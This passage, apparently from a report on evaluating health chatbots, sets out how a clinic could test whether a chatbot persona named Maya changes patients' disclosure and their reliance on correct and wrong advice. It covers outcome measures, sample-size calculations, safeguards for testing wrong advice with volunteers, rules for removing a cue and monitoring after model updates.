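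Comparing Maya with an unnamed chatbot tests whether the persona improves the chatbot, but not whether the chatbot is better than the clinic's existing paper form. If the clinic also wants to know whether to use a chatbot at all, it should randomly assign some patients to the paper form. The UK guidance advises evaluators to describe the comparison group clearly and to document the existing service before the new one replaces it.

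### What to record

| Outcome | Measure | Who takes part | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of disclosure | Share of the facts the clinic needs that the patient gives | Patients | Inference |
| Detail of disclosure | Usable facts per answer, counted by people who can't see the version | Patients | Adapted from published experiments |
| Accuracy of disclosure | Agreement with pharmacy records or a laboratory test | Patients who consent | Inference |
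| Reliance on advice | Share who follow correct advice and share who follow wrong advice | Volunteers with fictional cases | Published method |
| Checking | Share who consult a source before deciding, and whether they then decide correctly | Volunteers with fictional cases | Published method |
| Contact with a clinician | Share who make contact in time when they need to, and share who do so needlessly | Patients | Inference |
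| Understanding of data handling | Answers to a quiz on who can read the chat | Patients | Inference |

To measure completeness, clinicians first list what they need to know. For a patient on an antidepressant, the list might include the drug, the dose, how often the patient misses it, drinks per week, the most they drink in a day, and any sleeping tablets. A patient who gives four of these facts scores four out of six, and "none" counts as an answer. Detail needs a separate score, because "I drink a bit" and "about twenty a week, mostly on Saturdays" both answer the question about alcohol.

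Accuracy is harder to measure. A pharmacy's records show whether a patient collected a prescription, but not whether they took the tablets. A blood test can show recent heavy drinking. But if Maya announced the test before asking about alcohol, people would probably answer more honestly in every version, and any effect of the persona could disappear. After the conversation, the clinic could instead ask for permission to look at the records. It should report how many people agree in each version. If 60% of Maya's users agree and 45% of the others do, the two groups may no longer be comparable.

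Random assignment also allows an easier check, which is to compare how much drinking each group reports, as the Auckland trial did with loneliness. People tend to understate their drinking, so if Maya's users report more drinks than the others, they are probably being more honest.

For advice, the main result is discrimination, the share of people who follow correct advice minus the share who follow wrong advice. The clinic should report both shares as well, because Maya could raise both without changing the difference.

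*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found that 20 of 22 studies measured reliance by having people decide, see the AI's advice and then decide again. Researchers can then count how many people with a wrong first answer switch when the AI is right, and how many with a right first answer keep it when the AI is wrong. Comparing the two decisions separates people whom the advice influenced from people who would have made the same choice anyway.

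For Maya, it is probably better to measure only one decision, made after the advice. Patients usually ask a chatbot before they have made up their minds, and committing to an answer first may make them think harder than they normally would. A deployer can't tell from a single decision who would have chosen the advised action anyway, but with random assignment the share of such people should be about the same in every version, so a difference between versions still reflects the persona.

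The clinic also needs two figures for contact with a clinician, one for people who needed care and one for people who didn't. Maya might persuade more people with chest pain to call an ambulance and also send more people with colds to the emergency department. The clinic can get both from its appointment records, but it will miss patients who go elsewhere unless it asks them.

The quiz could ask patients whether their doctor, the chatbot's supplier, a family member who picks up their phone, and another patient can each read the conversation. It could also ask how long the supplier keeps a copy. Each question needs a "don't know" option, because someone who is unsure may still be careful. Patients who are confident and wrong are the most worrying, so the clinic should count them separately.

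If evaluation staff read the chats to code them for detail, the deployer has to mention these staff in the privacy notice and count "the evaluation team" as a correct answer in the quiz on who reads the chats.

### Why engagement and trust ratings can't replace these measures

Message counts and session lengths, which the clinic's software will record automatically, are unreliable measures of success. The clinic learns more from a single message, "Sertraline 50 mg, about twenty drinks a week," than from eleven messages that never mention alcohol. People may also send more messages because they didn't understand the first answer.

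Session length depends partly on the format. In the month-long ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, people who spoke with the engaging voice used the chatbot for longer each day than people who used text, but disclosed less. A clinic that used minutes of use to judge how much people disclosed to Maya's voice would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Satisfaction has the same weakness. Students in the AirHeart trial greatly preferred the moving coach, but their symptoms did not improve detectably more. A patient whom Maya wrongly reassures about a headache may also be very satisfied. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that advisers thought the relationship between engagement, adherence, symptoms and clinical outcomes may not be well understood.

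Researchers often rely on ratings too. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of how almost-human characters affect trust, found 46 studies that measured trust only by asking people. Seven measured behaviour, and people interacted directly with the agent in only two of those, both times in a game.

A questionnaire designed for health advice does somewhat better than a general one, but it is still a weak indicator of behaviour. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) tested their questionnaire on 385 UK adults. Each person read about a patient and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and waiting at home. They then saw advice from an AI model, chose again and rated their trust in the advice.

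Among the 146 people who at first disagreed with the AI, trust measured on Kopka and colleagues' scale had a correlation of 0.35 with switching to the AI's answer, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in who switched. The most widely used general scale had a correlation of 0.24, or about 6%. Kopka and colleagues conclude that their scale is more strongly associated with reliance, but a rough test based on the published correlations gives p = 0.09, so the difference could be due to chance.

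They also counted a switch as reliance whether or not the AI was right, so a high score on their scale doesn't show that someone trusted the right answers. The clinic could still use the four-question short version to help explain a result. For example, if Maya's users follow more wrong advice but don't report more trust, they may be reading less carefully.

Some experiments use money to measure trust. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants received 100 points and chose how many to send to an AI system. The researchers tripled that amount, and the AI decided how much to return. Participants made a real choice with something at stake, but they had been told that the AI was trying to maximise its own points, so the game measures whether people expect it to share. Someone could doubt that Maya would share points and still follow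 its advice about antidepressants.

None of these measures shows whether the advice deserves trust. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of research on AI ethics and fairness, criticises the field for confusing trust, which is a state of mind, with trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. Besides studying users, the clinic therefore has to get clinicians to grade the chatbot's answers.

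### How many people does the trial need?

The number depends on the smallest effect that would change the clinic's decision. Rearranging the formula applied earlier to the experiment on the name "Sam" gives the number of people in each group for a difference of d standard deviations:

n = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

For a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, this gives 2 × 14², or about 390 people per group and 785 in total. The factorial design can test both the name and the voice with the same 785 people, because each person is in one of the two groups for each cue.

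This saving applies only to the average effect of each cue. Suppose a voice makes people more open when the chatbot is called Maya but has no effect when the chatbot is unnamed. The voice's average effect would then be half its effect with the name, and the trial might miss it. To test whether one cue changes the effect of another by 0.2 standard deviations, the clinic would need about four times as many people.

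In the mammogram experiment, Langevin and colleagues aimed for 107 women for each of five versions. That number is reasonable for an overall test of whether the versions differ, but it can leave pairs of versions hard to compare. With 107 women per group, a comparison of two versions has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least 0.38 standard deviations.

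Detecting a change in discrimination takes more people because the comparison combines four percentages, each with its own sampling error. Suppose the clinic wants to detect the fall in the earlier invented example, from 55 points with an unnamed chatbot to 47 with a named one. Each person sees either correct or wrong advice, which makes four combinations of chatbot and advice.

| Cell | Share p who follow the advice | p × (1 − p) |
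|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, correct advice | 0.85 | 0.1275 |
| Unnamed, wrong advice | 0.30 | 0.2100 |
| Maya, correct advice | 0.92 | 0.0736 |
| Maya, wrong advice | 0.45 | 0.2475 |

The last column adds up to 0.6586, and the number of people in each cell is:

n = 2.8² × 0.6586 / 0.08² ≈ 810

The trial therefore needs about 3,230 people. The clinic can also test the title and the voice with the same people if it divides them evenly among all eight versions. Detecting a fall half as large would take four times as many people.

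Showing each person one correct and one wrong answer would roughly halve the number of people needed, to about 1,615. But the clinic would have to either correct the wrong answer immediately, which could change how people respond to the next one, or leave them misinformed for a few more minutes. It can avoid this problem by showing each person only one answer.

Other questions need very different numbers.

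| Question | Assumption | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the name change disclosure by 0.2 standard deviations? | One main test | 390 per group |
| Do any of three cues change it by 0.2? | Stricter threshold to allow for three tests | 520 per group |
| Does the name change accuracy by 0.2? | Half of patients consent to a check | 785 per group |
| Does timely contact with a clinician fall from 80% to 70%? | 5% of users have a warning symptom | 5,800 per group |

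A small clinic can't judge safety from its own appointment records, because it would need 290 people with a warning symptom in each group (last row), and most patients don't have one. Several clinics could run the trial together, or the clinic could rely on fictional cases to judge safety and review every real delay individually.

The analysis should include everyone the software assigned to a version, because the clinic needs an average that includes patients who never notice Maya's name or title. Landrum and colleagues, by contrast, kept only people who could identify the source of the advice.

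### Testing wrong advice safely

The clinic should never knowingly give wrong advice to someone with a real health question, but it can give wrong advice to volunteers who know that the patient is fictional. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports an experiment that the clinic could adapt. Its 1,298 UK participants imagined being at home with the symptoms from one of ten cases and chose what to do on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three physicians involved in writing each case had agreed on the best answer.

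In that experiment, participants who used a chatbot talked to a live language model. The clinic would instead need prepared replies, so that it can control which are wrong. The errors should be ones a current model might make, like the reply about eye strain in the study by Denecke and Gabarron. If almost everyone rejected the errors, Maya would look safe whatever its effect. Some wrong replies should err by being too alarming, because a persona that makes people follow every instruction could send them to hospital needlessly.

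In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026) worked with a physician to vary the urgency and risk of their fictional cases. A deployer who tested Maya across the same range would learn whether people follow its mistakes about insomnia but not those about chest pain.

The following safeguards are inferences from these studies and from ordinary research ethics:

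- Before the trial, an ethics committee reviews the cases. The UK guidance encourages evaluators to consult one, particularly if they withhold a service from some people.
- Volunteers learn before agreeing that the chatbot's advice may be wrong. People who have the symptoms in a case receive a different one.
- As soon as a volunteer decides, the screen states whether the advice was wrong, what clinicians recommend and why.
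- The volunteer then answers a question about the correct advice. Anyone who gets it wrong reads the explanation again and can talk to a member of staff.
- A week later, the clinic asks the question again to check that the wrong advice hasn't stuck.

Warning people that the advice may be wrong will probably make them more careful than they would be at home. Everyone gets the same warning, so it does not favour Maya or the unnamed assistant, but it could reduce the difference between them. Using fictional patients may make people less careful, since they risk nothing by following bad advice. The trial is therefore better at comparing Maya with the unnamed assistant than at predicting how many real patients would follow wrong advice.

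### Subgroups and repeated use

An average can hide harm to some patients. The UK guidance advises designing experiments to detect different effects on different groups. For Maya, the experiments on personas suggest comparing patients by health literacy, age, experience with chatbots and distrust of doctors. Language and cultural background matter too, particularly if a name seems to belong to one community. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* reports that humanlike design affected engagement and trust differently around the world, so a result from one country may not apply in another.

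The clinic should choose only a few groups to compare before the trial starts. Testing whether the effect of the name differs by 0.2 standard deviations between two equally large groups takes about 3,140 people, and more if one group is much smaller. If the clinic can't recruit that many, it can still publish each group's results with margins of error and interview people who disliked the persona.

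Ratings can also be hard to compare because the same score may not mean the same thing in every group. For example, older patients might avoid the ends of a scale. Researchers call a scale that works the same way across groups "measurement invariant", and *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) notes that scales for trust in AI have not been consistently tested for this. It is easier to compare whether people followed the advice.

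Effects may also change as patients get used to the chatbot, as they did in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. The clinic could measure the same outcomes at the first conversation, after a month and after three months. Each patient should keep the same version throughout, because switching between the named and unnamed versions would confuse patients and make the effects of each hard to separate.

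Repeated conversations with the same patient provide less information than the same number of conversations with different patients. Suppose 390 patients each have five conversations, and the amount a patient discloses has a correlation of 0.5 between any two of their conversations. Each patient's five conversations then provide as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent ones, so all 1,950 conversations provide about as much as 650 patients with one conversation each. Analysing the 1,950 as if they were independent would make the result look much more certain than it is.

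Repeated use also lets the clinic see what happens after the chatbot makes a mistake. In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, people decided in each round how many virtual coins to let a chatbot invest, saw the outcome and rated their trust. This showed how their behaviour and trust changed as the chatbot succeeded or failed. The clinic could give volunteers a series of fictional cases, correct each of the chatbot's mistakes as it happens and record whether the volunteers follow its next advice.

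The review by Abramson and colleagues includes two studies of system errors. They reached different conclusions about whether early or late mistakes damage trust more, but both found that trust can recover fairly quickly if the system then performs well. Quick recovery is only desirable if the system has become reliable again. If people forgive Maya faster than the unnamed assistant after the same mistake, and neither has improved, the persona is making their trust less accurate. No experiment seems to have tested this for a health persona.

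### Deciding in advance when to remove a cue

If the clinic waits for the results before deciding what counts as harm, it can always find a reason to keep a persona that staff and patients like. The UK Treasury's guide to evaluation, the Magenta Book, now recommends registering the evaluation plan beforehand, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury publishes ‘significantly revised’ Magenta Book*. The plan for Maya should state what the clinic will do in response to each result.

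| Result for a cue | Action |
|---|---|
| The trial can't rule out a fall of 8 points or more in discrimination | Remove the cue |
| People disclose more, but less accurately | Remove the cue |
| Disclosure shows no clear gain in completeness, detail or accuracy | Remove the cue, unless it has another proven benefit |
| The trial can't rule out a 10-point rise in confident mistakes about who reads the chat | Rewrite the privacy notice and test again, or remove the cue |
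| Clinicians find that the cue contributed to a serious delay in care | Suspend the cue and investigate |

These rules put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the persona. That is a value judgement, but a reasonable one, because the clinic can provide the same answers without a name, a title or a voice.

The burden matters because a result that isn't statistically significant can still be consistent with serious harm. With 810 people in each cell, the margin of error for the change in discrimination is about 5.6 points either way. If Maya's users scored 3 points lower than the others, the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 3. That difference would not be significant, but the clinic would still remove the name because the trial would not have ruled out a fall of 8 points.

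The clinic should base the 8-point limit on the likely consequences. If following wrong advice is much worse than ignoring correct advice, as it would be with chest pain, the limit should be stricter and the trial larger. An intake chatbot that only explains appointment times could have a looser limit. Patients should have a say in these limits, since they bear the risk.

### After launch and after each model update

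Regulators have not settled how to monitor chatbots of this kind. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them once they are in use (FDA, 2026). The paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The advisers who met in November 2025 said that monitoring after launch should mirror the evidence collected beforehand and follow trends over time. Maya may not legally be a medical device, but the clinic can still follow this advice by continuing to use the measures from its trial.

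A simple way to measure the persona's effect on disclosure is to keep a random 10% of patients on the unnamed version. If disclosure falls only among Maya's users, the persona is the likely cause. A fall in both groups probably has another cause, such as news of a data leak. With this split, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 2,180 patients in total, compared with 785 if the groups were equal. A busy service would reach that number without extra recruitment.

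The company that supplies the language model may also change it. Ramesh and colleagues built their own interface partly because companies regularly update the interfaces and models of commercial chatbots, which could have changed conditions during the study. The clinic should use a fixed version of the model during the trial and record the version with every conversation afterwards.

Before adopting an update, the clinic should test the new model on a set of medical questions, including some from frightened or mistaken patients, with and without the instructions for playing Maya. The factorial trial can't replace this test, because its participants all see the same prepared replies.

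Detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 12% takes about 3,800 independent answers with the persona and 3,800 without it. Asking both versions the same questions should reduce this number. Clinicians can't easily grade thousands of answers, so another model could grade them first if clinicians check a random sample and every answer that model marks as dangerous. Even if none of 300 answers is dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

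If the update changes the advice or makes Maya noticeably warmer, the clinic should repeat the trial with fictional cases before patients see the new version. If only the speed or layout changes, a smaller check of disclosure and the privacy quiz may be enough. The FDA describes plans that specify in advance which changes a manufacturer may make to a device. The clinic could write a similar plan, listing which changes require a new trial and who can switch Maya off.
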